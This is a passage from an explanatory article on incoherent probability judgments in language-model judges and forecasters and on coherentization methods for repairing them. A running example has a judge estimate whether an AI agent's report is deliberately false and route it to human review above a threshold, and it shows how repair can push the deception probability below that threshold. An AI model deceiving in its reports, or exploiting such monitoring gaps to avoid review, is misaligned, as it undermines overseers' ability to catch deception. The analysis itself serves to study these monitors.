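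They also read some of the verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In several cases, the judge described a safety problem in its comments on helpfulness or warnings but still marked the response as safe. This is the same contradiction as in Liao and colleagues' test, between a particular fault and the broad category that contains it, but within a single answer.

### Scores, comparisons and cycles

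Many judges rate responses for quality instead of checking them against rules. They either score each response or choose the better of two, and these judgments can also conflict. Tests of these judges check whether a judge's preferences are consistent, meaning that they fit a single ranking, but not whether its probabilities are coherent.

A judge's verdicts can form a cycle even when its probabilities are coherent. Suppose a judge gives each of three rankings of responses A, B and C a probability of 1/3: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Then "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" each have a probability of 2/3. These probabilities are coherent, but a judge that reports only the likelier winner of each pair will pick A over B, B over C and C over A. Every ranking without ties makes one or two of the three claims true, so the probabilities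 are incoherent only if they add up to less than 1 or more than 2.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured both kinds of conflict in judges that are now old. They counted a conflict whenever a judge's scores and its comparison disagreed, including when two responses had equal scores but one won the comparison. With scores from 1 to 5, some equal-score conflicts are bound to happen, because a judge may see a difference too small to be worth a point. They also counted how many sets of five responses had at least one cycle or contradiction between ties.

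The proposed remedy uses the model's token probabilities. The judge scores on a 100-point scale, and the final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. On a five-point scale, for example, one response might have a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another might have chances of 90% and 10%. A plain score would be 4 for both, but the weighted averages would be 4.4 and 4.1. For comparisons, the method adds up each outcome's probabilities over the two orders of presentation and picks the outcome with the largest total.

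| Judge | Score–comparison conflicts | Sets of five with a violation | Comparisons that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

The large drop in violations is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues found that most of the original violations involved ties, with A equal to B and B equal to C but A not equal to C. That pattern isn't clearly irrational, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. The original method also recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdict changed after the responses swapped places, so many "ties" were effects of position. The new method breaks most ties, which removes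 most chances for this kind of violation. Breaking ties also raises accuracy automatically, because a tie counted as wrong whenever the reference had a winner, and even a coin toss would get about half of those cases right.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests stronger models with a suite called SAGE. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. The six answers come from models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version. Verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on the order for 25.0% of pairs in the hard version and 7.2% in the easy version. For OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 43.6% and 14.3%.

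A second measure counts how many of a question's 30 verdicts would have to change before they fit one ranking, with ties allowed. The averages on the hard version were 4.08 for Gemini and 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat. Most of these changes are again due to the effect of order. Each pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, which accounts for 0.250 × 15 = 3.75 of Gemini's changes and 6.54 of GPT-5-Chat's. That leaves only 0.33 and 0.16 changes per question for contradictions among different pairs. In this test, judges often contradict themselves on a close comparison, but stable preferences that run in a circle seem to be rare.

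On the hard version, scores and comparisons agreed in only 41.5% of cases for GPT-5-Chat, the best of the 13 models, and 32.5% for Gemini. On the easy version, they agreed in 77.7% and 68.5% of cases, respectively.

Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. To test this, they had the judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to all the pairs. Order effects fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed to turn the judgments into a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. This supports their explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained.

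Human judgments are also an imperfect standard here. When 20 graduate students compared answers to 50 of the questions, their verdicts depended on the order for 33.2% of the hard pairs, a higher rate than Gemini's and a lower one than GPT-5-Chat's. But different students judged the two orders, so this figure, unlike the models' figures, includes ordinary disagreement between people.

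## What makes the probabilities incoherent?

The order of two responses, the other rules on a list and the wording of a negation can all change a judge's verdict even when the facts stay the same. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar measured how much such details affect probabilities, using forecasts of stock returns instead of judgments about text. They drew 100 stock-days between August and December 2025, with two stocks on each of 50 trading dates. They gave a model a stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and had it forecast the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four bins: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a smaller rise, and a rise of at least one standard deviation. These bins combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "a smaller fall or a smaller rise", and the researchers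 asked about one event per request.

Across 15 models, the average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 means that at least one probability would have to change by about 0.2 to make the answers coherent. GPT-OSS's incoherence was small but too large to come from rounding, since its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

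The more coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between arbitrage profit and Brier score. The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Some had trained on data from after these dates, which may have helped them. Andrews and Sarkar ran their remaining experiments on GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released before the first date.

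### Small changes to the prompt

| Change to the request | Effect on GPT-OSS's arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add a count of past returns in each bin | Lower |
| Add instructions to count past returns, then use judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Somewhat higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
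| Ask about all 14 events together | Close to zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant personal note | Usually higher, up to about tenfold |

In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model gave 0.4000 to a smaller fall, 0.3833 to a smaller rise and 0.8167 to either of them, although the first two numbers sum to 0.7833. These probabilities are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model had probably counted how many of the 60 returns fell into each range, and its counts in separate requests differed by two. This would explain why supplying the counts helped. It might also explain why the instructions and the headline hurt, since both gave the model a reason to adjust the counts, and adjustments are more likely than counts to differ between sessions. Andrews and Sarkar did not test this explanation.

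Even the note "I had coffee this morning, by the way" raised the profit significantly. The largest effects came from a note that expressed optimism and one that said the requester's gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. To see how the second note could have such a large effect, suppose it pulls every answer a tenth of the way toward 0.7. The probability of an event then rises from 0.40 to 0.43 and that of its complement from 0.60 to 0.61, so they sum to 1.04. A bettor could make 0.02 from this pair alone, about ten times GPT-OSS's usual profit.

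Averaging helped little because GPT-OSS gave the same answer in all five rounds for 95% of the questions, so most of its incoherence was not random variation between repeats. Potash likewise found incoherence that persisted after rewording in four of seven frontier models. Asking about all 14 events at once nearly eliminated the incoherence, and a shared conversation similarly reduced it for Filbry and colleagues' forecasters.

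### Questions with more logical links

Incoherence also increased when questions linked two stocks or several days. For two stocks, Andrews and Sarkar added 16 joint events, one for each combination of bins, and the average profit rose by 0.0024. Adding events can never lower this profit, so they also compared sets of equal size, each with four events about one stock alone and four about both. In a linked set, the four joint events covered every way one of the single-stock events could happen, so their probabilities had to sum to that event's probability. In a dispersed set, the joint events belonged to different single-stock events, so this constraint did not apply.

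The profit was 0.0010 higher for linked sets than for dispersed ones with two stocks, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test with two days. The linked sets revealed contradictions that the dispersed sets did not. Linking the questions could not affect GPT-OSS's answers, since each request contained one question and didn't identify its set. However, showing the returns of a second stock did affect the answers, making forecasts about a single stock less coherent.

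### Support theory and the conjunction fallacy

The sums of an evaluator's probabilities often err in the same direction. Changes to a prompt can explain why answers shift, but not this pattern. Jev's probabilities for three exclusive labels, for example, summed to more than 1 on nearly every item. People tend to make the same error. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, attributes it to how people judge descriptions of events, since naming a possibility draws attention to it and makes it seem more likely. The theory predicts that the probabilities people give a claim and its negation will sum to about 1, that those they give three or more exhaustive alternatives will sum to more than 1, and that spelling out an event's parts will raise the probability they give it.

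Li and colleagues tested the last two predictions. Jev's three-label sums fit the theory, but Qwen's next-token probabilities usually summed to less than 1. Contrary to the theory, spelling out the alternatives lowered the probability for both. "Either Y or Z" means the same as "not X" here, but its probability was lower by an average of 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen.

A more famous error is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone. In 1983, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with discrimination. In some versions of the task, over 80% of participants ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) argues that confusing features of the task inflated this figure. When experimenters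 used bets or added a third option, "bank teller and not a feminist", the rate usually fell to between 10% and 50%.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that Jev answered the original version of a similar problem correctly in all 500 responses and an edited version wrongly in all 500. It gave the correct statement in the edited version an average probability of less than 3%. Jev may have learned the answer to a well-known puzzle without learning the rule. The 1,000 responses are weaker evidence than they seem because they are repeats of two problems in two answer orders.

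### Noise that shifts the average

Costello and Watts propose that people follow the rules of probability but have unreliable memories. In their model, a person estimates how likely an event is by recalling past episodes and counting those in which it happened. The person misreads each episode with probability d. If the event happened in a proportion p of the episodes, the person correctly counts (1 − d)p of them and wrongly counts d(1 − p), so the average estimate is

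(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d.

These random errors pull estimates toward 0.5 because there are many more chances to count a rare event falsely than to miss it. With d = 0.1, the average estimate is 0.14 for an event with a probability of 0.05, and 0.86 for one with a probability of 0.95.

For a claim and its negation, the two biases cancel:

(1 − 2d)p + d + (1 − 2d)(1 − p) + d = 1.

For three alternatives of which exactly one is true, they don't:

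(1 − 2d)(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) + 3d = 1 + d.

With n alternatives, the average sum is 1 + (n − 2)d. The model therefore predicts an average of 1 for two alternatives and 1 + d for three, which matches the pattern support theory describes without assuming that people treat pairs specially. It also predicts that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) will average zero, because the biases in the two added terms cancel those in the two subtracted terms. Costello and Watts found that the average for people's answers was very close to zero, even though the individual estimates were biased.

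Li and colleagues did not fit the noise model to Jev, but their averages allow a rough test. Jev's probabilities for three labels summed to 1.14 on average, which implies d = 0.14. The model then predicts that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1 on average, but Jev's summed to 1.054, so noise alone does not fit these averages.

| Question | Coherent average | Noise model, d = 0.14 | Jev's average |
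|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Is it either Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.624 |
| Is it not X? | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.674 |

The first row matches because d was calculated from it, but the model predicted the second correctly. The model fails only on questions with "not", mostly because of the sentence pairs in ChaosNLI. On those, Jev gave negated statements 0.029 more than the coherent average, while on the medical questions it gave them 0.029 less, which is closer to the prediction.

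Jev's nearly identical answers to repeated questions don't rule out the noise model. If a person recalls enough episodes, the misreadings average out to a stable bias and the estimate barely varies. Other results are harder to reconcile with the noise model. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to an average of about 1.13 when it was uncertain about the statement and 1.01 when it was confident, but the noise model predicts 1 in both cases. With d = 0.14, average estimates should stay between 0.14 and 0.86, yet Jev gave some statements less than 0.1 and others more than 0.9. Qwen's next-token probabilities fit even worse, because a three-label sum of 0.71 would require a negative d.

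Noise also can't fully explain the conjunction fallacy. In the noise model, people commit the fallacy when random errors reverse the order of two similar estimates. This can happen at most half the time, so Jev's 500 wrong answers in a row must have another cause.

### A prior that pulls answers toward 0.5

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same pull without a faulty memory. They suggest that the brain estimates probabilities from a few mental samples. Raw frequencies in small samples are often too extreme. An event with a 10% chance will not occur at all in five samples 59% of the time, and the raw estimate would then be zero. To avoid this, the brain combines the samples with a prior, an initial assumption about which probabilities are likely. If the event occurs in M of N samples, the estimate is

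(M + β) / (N + 2β),

where β is the strength of the prior. With five samples, β = 1 and no occurrences, the estimate is 1/7, or about 0.14, instead of zero. This makes estimates more accurate at the cost of coherence, because the brain applies the same correction to every event regardless of how the events are related.

The sampler's average estimate is the same as the noise model's, with d = β / (N + 2β), so it also fails to explain Jev's answers to questions with "not". Its simplest version also predicts too much variation between repeated answers. Five samples and β = 1 would give about the right d for Jev, but repeated estimates near 0.5 would have a standard deviation of about 0.16. Jev's repeated answers differed by only 0.012 on average. A much larger sample and a much stronger prior could match both d and the small variation, but the prior would then no longer be a correction for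 having few samples.

*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* uses the sampler to explain why more coherent judgments tend to be more accurate in people. Estimates based on more samples vary less and depend less on the prior, which makes them both more accurate and more coherent. Something similar could explain the correlation of 0.91 across language models. A simpler possible explanation is that some models count past returns in the stock task more carefully, which would also improve both.

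Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for the human pattern in four older models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They asked the models for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics and society, and combined the answers into sums that equal zero if the probabilities are coherent. One such sum was P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). If every answer contained the same upward shift, this sum would be off by one shift, because it has two positive terms and one negative. Sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms would average zero, and those with two extra positive terms would be off by two shifts.

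All four models showed this pattern, and the larger models deviated less. The models' answers to repeated questions also varied most near 0.5, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the sampler to the noise model, mainly because other research describes next-word prediction as a form of implicit Bayesian inference. They acknowledge that their data do not clearly distinguish the two explanations. The sums also don't rule out a much cruder explanation, since a model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce the same pattern.

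### GPT-5 compared with people

GPT-5, a newer model, behaved quite differently. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used answers that 553 Americans gave shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person estimated 78 probabilities, such as the chance that Joe Biden would win Ohio, or both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 answered the same questions 553 times, each time playing a person with one participant's age, gender, education and home state.

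| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from 1, Trump wins a state + Biden wins it | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average gap from 1, four combined results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "Both" more probable than one of its parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Either" less probable than one of its parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The people's answers are also a problem for the noise model. It predicts that the probabilities of four exclusive results will sum to 1 + 2d on average, and d cannot sensibly exceed 0.5, because at that value the answers carry no information. The largest average excess the model allows is therefore 1, well below the 1.25 in the table.

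The experiment's design partly explains GPT-5's nearly perfect sums. To imitate human working memory, Imannezhad and colleagues let the model see only its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so GPT-5 could see its estimate for one candidate when it answered about the other, and could get the second estimate by subtraction. By the eighth question about a combination of states, it could no longer see any of those six answers. The remaining errors were in comparisons between combinations and single states, where limited access to earlier answers would do the most harm. Nobody varied the number of visible answers to check this.

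Knowledge of the election result does not explain GPT-5's low error rates. When Imannezhad and colleagues asked about unnamed candidates in 2028, its error rates on "both" and "either" fell further, to 12.9% and 14.7%. In the main test, the simulated people who made more errors on "both" also made more on "either", with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 for real people. Imannezhad and colleagues suspect that a single mechanism causes both errors, but caution that the low error rates may have produced the correlation.

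### Is incoherence unavoidable?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way language models choose words prevents their stated probabilities from being fully coherent. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a model divides its next-token probability among the numbers in three possible forecasts.

| Weight in the model | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
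| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each forecast is coherent, but if the model always writes the most likely number, it will answer 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". The last answer is 30% because two of the forecasts, with a combined weight of 0.6, give that number. If these answers set the prices of bets that pay $100, the model will pay $70 in total for bets on A and B, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. Choosing numbers at random according to their weights makes the problem worse, since the model can then give different answers to the same question.

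The argument depends on how a researcher interprets the probabilities. Goldstein notes that a person uncertain between the three forecasts would average them, which gives 21%, 25% and 46%. These averages are coherent, and software could calculate them from the model's token probabilities instead of letting the model write one number. Goldstein also accepts that a model can avoid the trap within a single conversation, where it can take its earlier answers into account.

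The argument also requires the model to be quite uncertain about which number to write. In Goldstein's example, five random answers about A would all agree only about 1.5% of the time. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, GPT-OSS gave the same answer all five times on 95% of the questions. Goldstein's mechanism is possible, but it probably explains little of the incoherence in that test.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a model trained only to predict text is not irrational if its probabilities are incoherent, because the text itself is full of contradictions. If the text often affirms both a claim and its negation, an accurate model of it may give each a probability above 50%. Training a model to be truthful changes this, because it gives the model's internal states the aim of being true. Coherence serves that aim, since for any incoherent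 set of probabilities, some coherent set has a better Brier score however the facts turn out.

Some researchers measure a model's belief in a claim by its next-token probabilities for yes and no. These internal probabilities could be coherent even if the probabilities the model writes in its answers are not. Goldstein replies that the internal probabilities would still not be beliefs, because a person's beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, while a language model selects words by their probability. On this view, the model's choices could still be exploited. The objection matters less when software uses a judge's token probabilities directly, because the software then makes the decision.

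Contradictory training text may cause incoherence as well as excuse it. Hofweber and colleagues describe related work in which they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text and controlled how incoherent the text was. The model's probabilities appeared to be more incoherent when the text was more incoherent. Post-training does not reliably remove the problem. In Chen and Li's test, a small Qwen model broke the complement rule far more badly after post-training than before.

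## How can incoherent probabilities be repaired, and did it help human forecasters?

Software can make a judge's probabilities coherent after the judge has answered, without retraining the judge or changing the prompt. Researchers developed this method, called coherentization, for human forecasters, who are rarely coherent when they judge many related events. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students for the chances of simple and complex weather events. No student answered coherently, but an optimization procedure found coherent probabilities close to the students' own.

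### The nearest coherent set

Osherson and Vardi (2006) proposed a general rule, the coherent approximation principle, in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*. It replaces the stated probabilities with the coherent set that has the smallest sum of squared differences from them. Mathematicians call this set the projection of the stated probabilities. With the incidence matrix M and the distribution π over atoms from the betting test, the problem is

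minimize over π: Σᵢ (Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ − pᵢ)², subject to πⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ πⱼ = 1.

This is a quadratic program, since the quantity to minimize contains squares and the constraints are linear.

For the agent's report, the judge's probabilities for the three exclusive claims sum to 1.10, so the repair has to remove 0.10. Let t be the cut to "no false statement" and s the cut to each of the two subcategories, so t + 2s = 0.10. The probability of "contains a false statement" must rise by t so that it and the probability of "no false statement" still sum to 1. The sum of squared changes is then 2t² + 2s², which is smallest when s = 2t, giving t = 0.02 and s = 0.04.

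| Claim about the report | Stated | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| It contains no false statement | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| It is false by mistake | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| It is deliberately false | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| It contains a false statement | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The subcategories move twice as far as the other two claims because the judge's answers of 0.55 and 0.45 already agree with each other, so changing one requires changing the other. The repaired probability of a false statement is 0.47, which is still below the 0.5 threshold for human review, so no person reviews this report.

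That outcome depends on which questions the developer asked. If the developer had asked about each subcategory four times and got the same answers, the repair would put "contains a false statement" at 0.50, and the report would go to a reviewer. The principle counts every answer as separate evidence of equal quality, even when it repeats another.

### A guarantee about the total

The repaired probabilities have a lower total squared error than the stated ones, whatever the truth about the report.

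| If the report is | Total error, stated | Total error, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.5575 | 0.5535 |
| Mistaken | 1.1575 | 1.1535 |
| Deceptive | 1.2575 | 1.2535 |

The total squared error falls by 0.004 in each case, but the error on a single answer can rise. If the report is accurate, the errors on "no false statement" and its complement each rise from 0.2025 to 0.2209. The combined error on the two subcategories falls by slightly more than this combined rise. If the report is deceptive, the repair lowers the probability of the claim a safety reviewer cares about most from 0.25 to 0.21, and the error on it rises from 0.5625 to 0.6241.

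Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. They also proved that no other set has a total penalty as low as or lower than a coherent set's in every outcome.

The theorem covers every continuous proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty that forecasters expect to be lowest if they state their actual beliefs. Squared error is proper. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. Absolute error isn't proper, because the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying 0.6 and 0.47 for saying 0.65. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) proves that a condition weaker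 than continuity is sufficient for the result.

For squared error, the proof is geometric. The projection is the nearest point of the solid that the coherent sets form, whose corners are the possible outcomes. From that point, the direction to any corner makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction back to the stated probabilities. By Pythagoras's theorem,

error of the stated set ≥ error of the repaired set + squared distance between the two sets.

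The two sides are equal if the angle is 90 degrees, as it is for the agent's report, where the squared distance is 0.02² + 0.04² + 0.04² + 0.02² = 0.004. If the forecaster broke an inequality, the gain can be larger than the squared distance in some outcomes. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 0.95 to an event and 0.55 to a broader event that includes it. The projection gives both 0.75. This lowers the total by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only the broader one happens.

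The guaranteed gain from the repair is proportional to the square of the violation, so small violations yield very small gains. If the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to r more or less than 1, the repair lowers their average squared error by r²/4. Jev's average gap on negations was 0.064, and repairing a pair with that gap lowers the error by only 0.001.

The guarantee also requires the distance to match the score. The linear program for the betting test minimizes the largest single change, and it gave a different "nearest" set for the agent's report, about (0.517, 0.267, 0.217, 0.483). This set is also coherent, but if the report is accurate, the set's total squared error is 0.585, worse than the judge's original 0.5575.

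### Repairing a thousand forecasts

The quadratic program has one variable per atom, so like the linear program it can become very large. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues worked with events built from 30 basic ones, which makes more than a billion atoms. No known method is fast in all such cases. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1 to each of many logical statements. These answers are coherent only if all the statements can be true together. Checking whether they can is a classic NP-hard problem, which a fast general method for coherent repair would also solve quickly.

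The proposed shortcut repairs small groups of related events in turn. One group might be a claim and its negation, and another might be A, B, and "A and B". The algorithm replaces the probabilities in the first group with the nearest coherent ones, moves to the next group using the updated numbers, and cycles through all the groups until the probabilities barely change.

On the agent's report, one group contains the broad category and its two subcategories, and the other contains the broad category and its complement.

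| | No false statement | By mistake | Deliberate | Contains a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.550 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| After repairing the subcategory group | 0.550 | 0.267 | 0.217 | 0.483 |
| After repairing the complement pair | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.217 | 0.467 |
| After a second round of both | 0.531 | 0.261 | 0.211 | 0.469 |
| Limit | 0.530 | 0.260 | 0.210 | 0.470 |

Each step projects onto a set that contains every possible outcome, so no step can raise the total squared error. A user can therefore stop after any step and have forecasts at least as good as the originals. On five collections of human forecasts, the algorithm converged within ten rounds. The largest collection, with 1,598 distinct events, took about ten seconds on a computer of the time. The earlier method, which used simulated annealing, took several hours.

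This method is faster, but its result may be coherent only within each group. For example, the judge described earlier gave each of three faults a probability of 0.5 and any two of them together a probability of 0. An algorithm that repairs pairs would leave these incoherent answers unchanged. If some of the rules are inequalities, the process can also end at a coherent set that isn't the nearest one.

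### Other distances give other repairs

The choice of distance hardly matters for the agent's report. With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that Hess and Levine examine, the repaired probabilities are about (0.525, 0.260, 0.215, 0.475), within 0.005 of the least-squares repair. The choice matters more for probabilities near 0 and 1. The next table shows repairs of two pairs of probabilities for a claim and its negation: the earlier pair of 0.89 and 0.01, and a pair of 0.5 and 0.1.

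| Distance | What the repair does | 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Adds the same amount to both | 0.940, 0.060 | 0.70, 0.30 |
| KL, as in Hess and Levine | Adds the same amount to both log-odds | 0.966, 0.034 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Generalized KL | Multiplies both by the same factor | 0.989, 0.011 | 0.83, 0.17 |

The last row is ordinary rescaling, probably the first thing a programmer would try. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) shows that rescaling the probabilities in a partition minimizes a generalized form of KL divergence. Rescaling never worsens the score under the proper scoring rule that corresponds to this divergence, but it can worsen squared error. If the claim given 0.89 turns out to be false, rescaling raises the pair's total squared error from 1.77 to 1.96.

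One drawback of minimizing squared distance is that it can erase small probabilities. Suppose a judge gives 0.90 to "no false statement", 0.60 to "false by mistake" and 0.05 to "deliberately false". Taking equal amounts from all three would push the last below zero, so the projection sets it to zero and takes the remaining excess equally from the other two, which gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Rescaling would have reduced the 5% probability of deception to about 3%, and a KL repair can't turn a positive probability into zero either.

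One way to choose a distance is to ask how the errors arose. Least squares gives the most likely coherent answers if each stated probability is the correct one plus random noise of the same size everywhere. Hess and Levine show that if each stated probability is instead a frequency from independent trials, the right choice is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, with more weight on answers based on more trials. This case resembles estimating a model's probability by sampling it repeatedly. Neither assumption fits a judge whose errors lean in one direction, as Jev's leaned toward "yes". Another way is to choose the score that matters and use the distance that matches it. Hess and Levine's restatement of the theorem shows that, under that score, the repair lowers the penalty by at least the measured incoherence, whatever the outcome.

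### Repair first or average first?

Anyone combining incoherent probabilities from several forecasters has to resolve the disagreements between forecasters and remove the contradictions within each forecaster's probabilities. Pettigrew asks whether the order matters, using an example in which two flu experts give probabilities for a pandemic in a certain year and for no pandemic that year. Amira gives 0.5 and 0.1, and Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6. Amira's opinion has a weight of 0.4 and Benito's has a weight of 0.6.

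With ordinary averages and a repair that uses squared distance, the pandemic gets 0.46 whether averaging or repair comes first. If the repair rescales instead, the order matters. Averaging first gives 0.32 and 0.40, which rescale to 0.44 and 0.56. Rescaling first turns Amira's answers into 0.83 and 0.17 and Benito's into 0.25 and 0.75, which average to 0.54 and 0.46. Rescaling first gives Amira's probabilities more influence because they had the smaller total.

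Pettigrew proves that, within a broad family of distances, squared distance is the only one that always agrees with ordinary averaging on a partition, and generalized KL is the only one that always agrees with geometric averaging, which multiplies the forecasts instead of adding them. A reason to prefer one method of averaging is therefore also a reason to prefer the repair that uses the matching distance, though the results don't show which pair is better. Pettigrew also assumes that the experts' actual beliefs are incoherent, whereas a language model's contradictions may come from the readout.

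The coherent approximation principle can repair and combine people's probabilities in one step, by finding the single coherent set closest to everyone's answers. It also works when people skip questions, a case studied in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson, Kulkarni and Poor, 2008). In that case, an ordinary average can be incoherent even if every expert is coherent.

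But skipping a question can change the combined probabilities even when an expert's other answers imply the missing one, as Pettigrew describes in a blog post, *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017). In the example, exactly one of three events occurs. Amira gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Benito gives the first two 0.2 and 0.6 and skips the third, although coherence commits Benito to 0.2. If Benito states that answer, the combined probabilities are 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. If not, they are 0.2625, 0.6125 and 0.125, so the second event ends up at 0.6125 although both experts gave it 0.6 and both were coherent. Dividing each expert's distance by the number of questions answered doesn't fix this, and Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, rejects four further proposals. A developer who pools several judges can avoid the problem by asking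 all of them the same questions.

### What repair and averaging did for people's forecasts

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues tested their algorithm on forecasts from five earlier studies. In these studies, 47 business students predicted stocks, 31 students predicted economic indicators, two groups of basketball fans (29 and 36 people) each predicted a Houston Rockets game, and 17 Houston homeowners judged local house prices and pollution. Each person gave probabilities for 10 simple events and 24 compound ones, such as "A and B" or "A or not B".

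The table gives the average person's Brier score in four conditions. In the last one, the algorithm pooled everyone's answers and repaired them together.

| Forecasts | Original | Each person repaired | Plain average | Pooled and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economy | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
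| Basketball, second game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's answers lowered the error by 9% to 19%. Averaging the answers across people, which uses no logic, lowered it more in four of the five groups. Pooling and repairing together gave errors 3% to 14% lower than averaging alone.

The theorem guarantees that individual repair brings some improvement, so only the size of that improvement is informative. Even after repair, the average forecaster on stocks or on housing scored worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 0.5 to every question.

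A second measure, called slope, is more informative because the theorem doesn't cover it. Slope is the average probability a person gave to events that happened minus the average for those that didn't. Individual repair raised the slope in all five groups, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks and from 0.129 to 0.210 for housing. Part of the increase may come from logic alone. "A and B" happens less often than A, so lowering its probability below that of A helps separate true events from false ones without any knowledge of stocks or housing. Pooled forecasts had a lower slope than individually repaired ones in four of the five groups.

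A study of professionals lets us check how much of the gain requires any knowledge. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British intelligence analysts a fictional case in which a detained man belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe, and which of those traits the man had. Assuming the traits are independent within a tribe, the correct probabilities that he belonged to each of the four tribes were 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31.

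Half of the analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard technique in which they rate every piece of evidence against every hypothesis. Their probabilities for the four tribes summed to 1.77 on average, compared with 1.54 for analysts who worked as they liked. The difference could be due to chance, but the technique clearly didn't make the probabilities coherent. When the analysts judged only whether the man was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two answers summed to 0.95 and 0.98 in the two groups. Support theory predicts this difference between judging four tribes and judging two categories.

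Mandel and colleagues repaired the answers by replacing them with the nearest set of probabilities that sums to 1. For instance, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 become 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. The analysts' average absolute error fell by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15.

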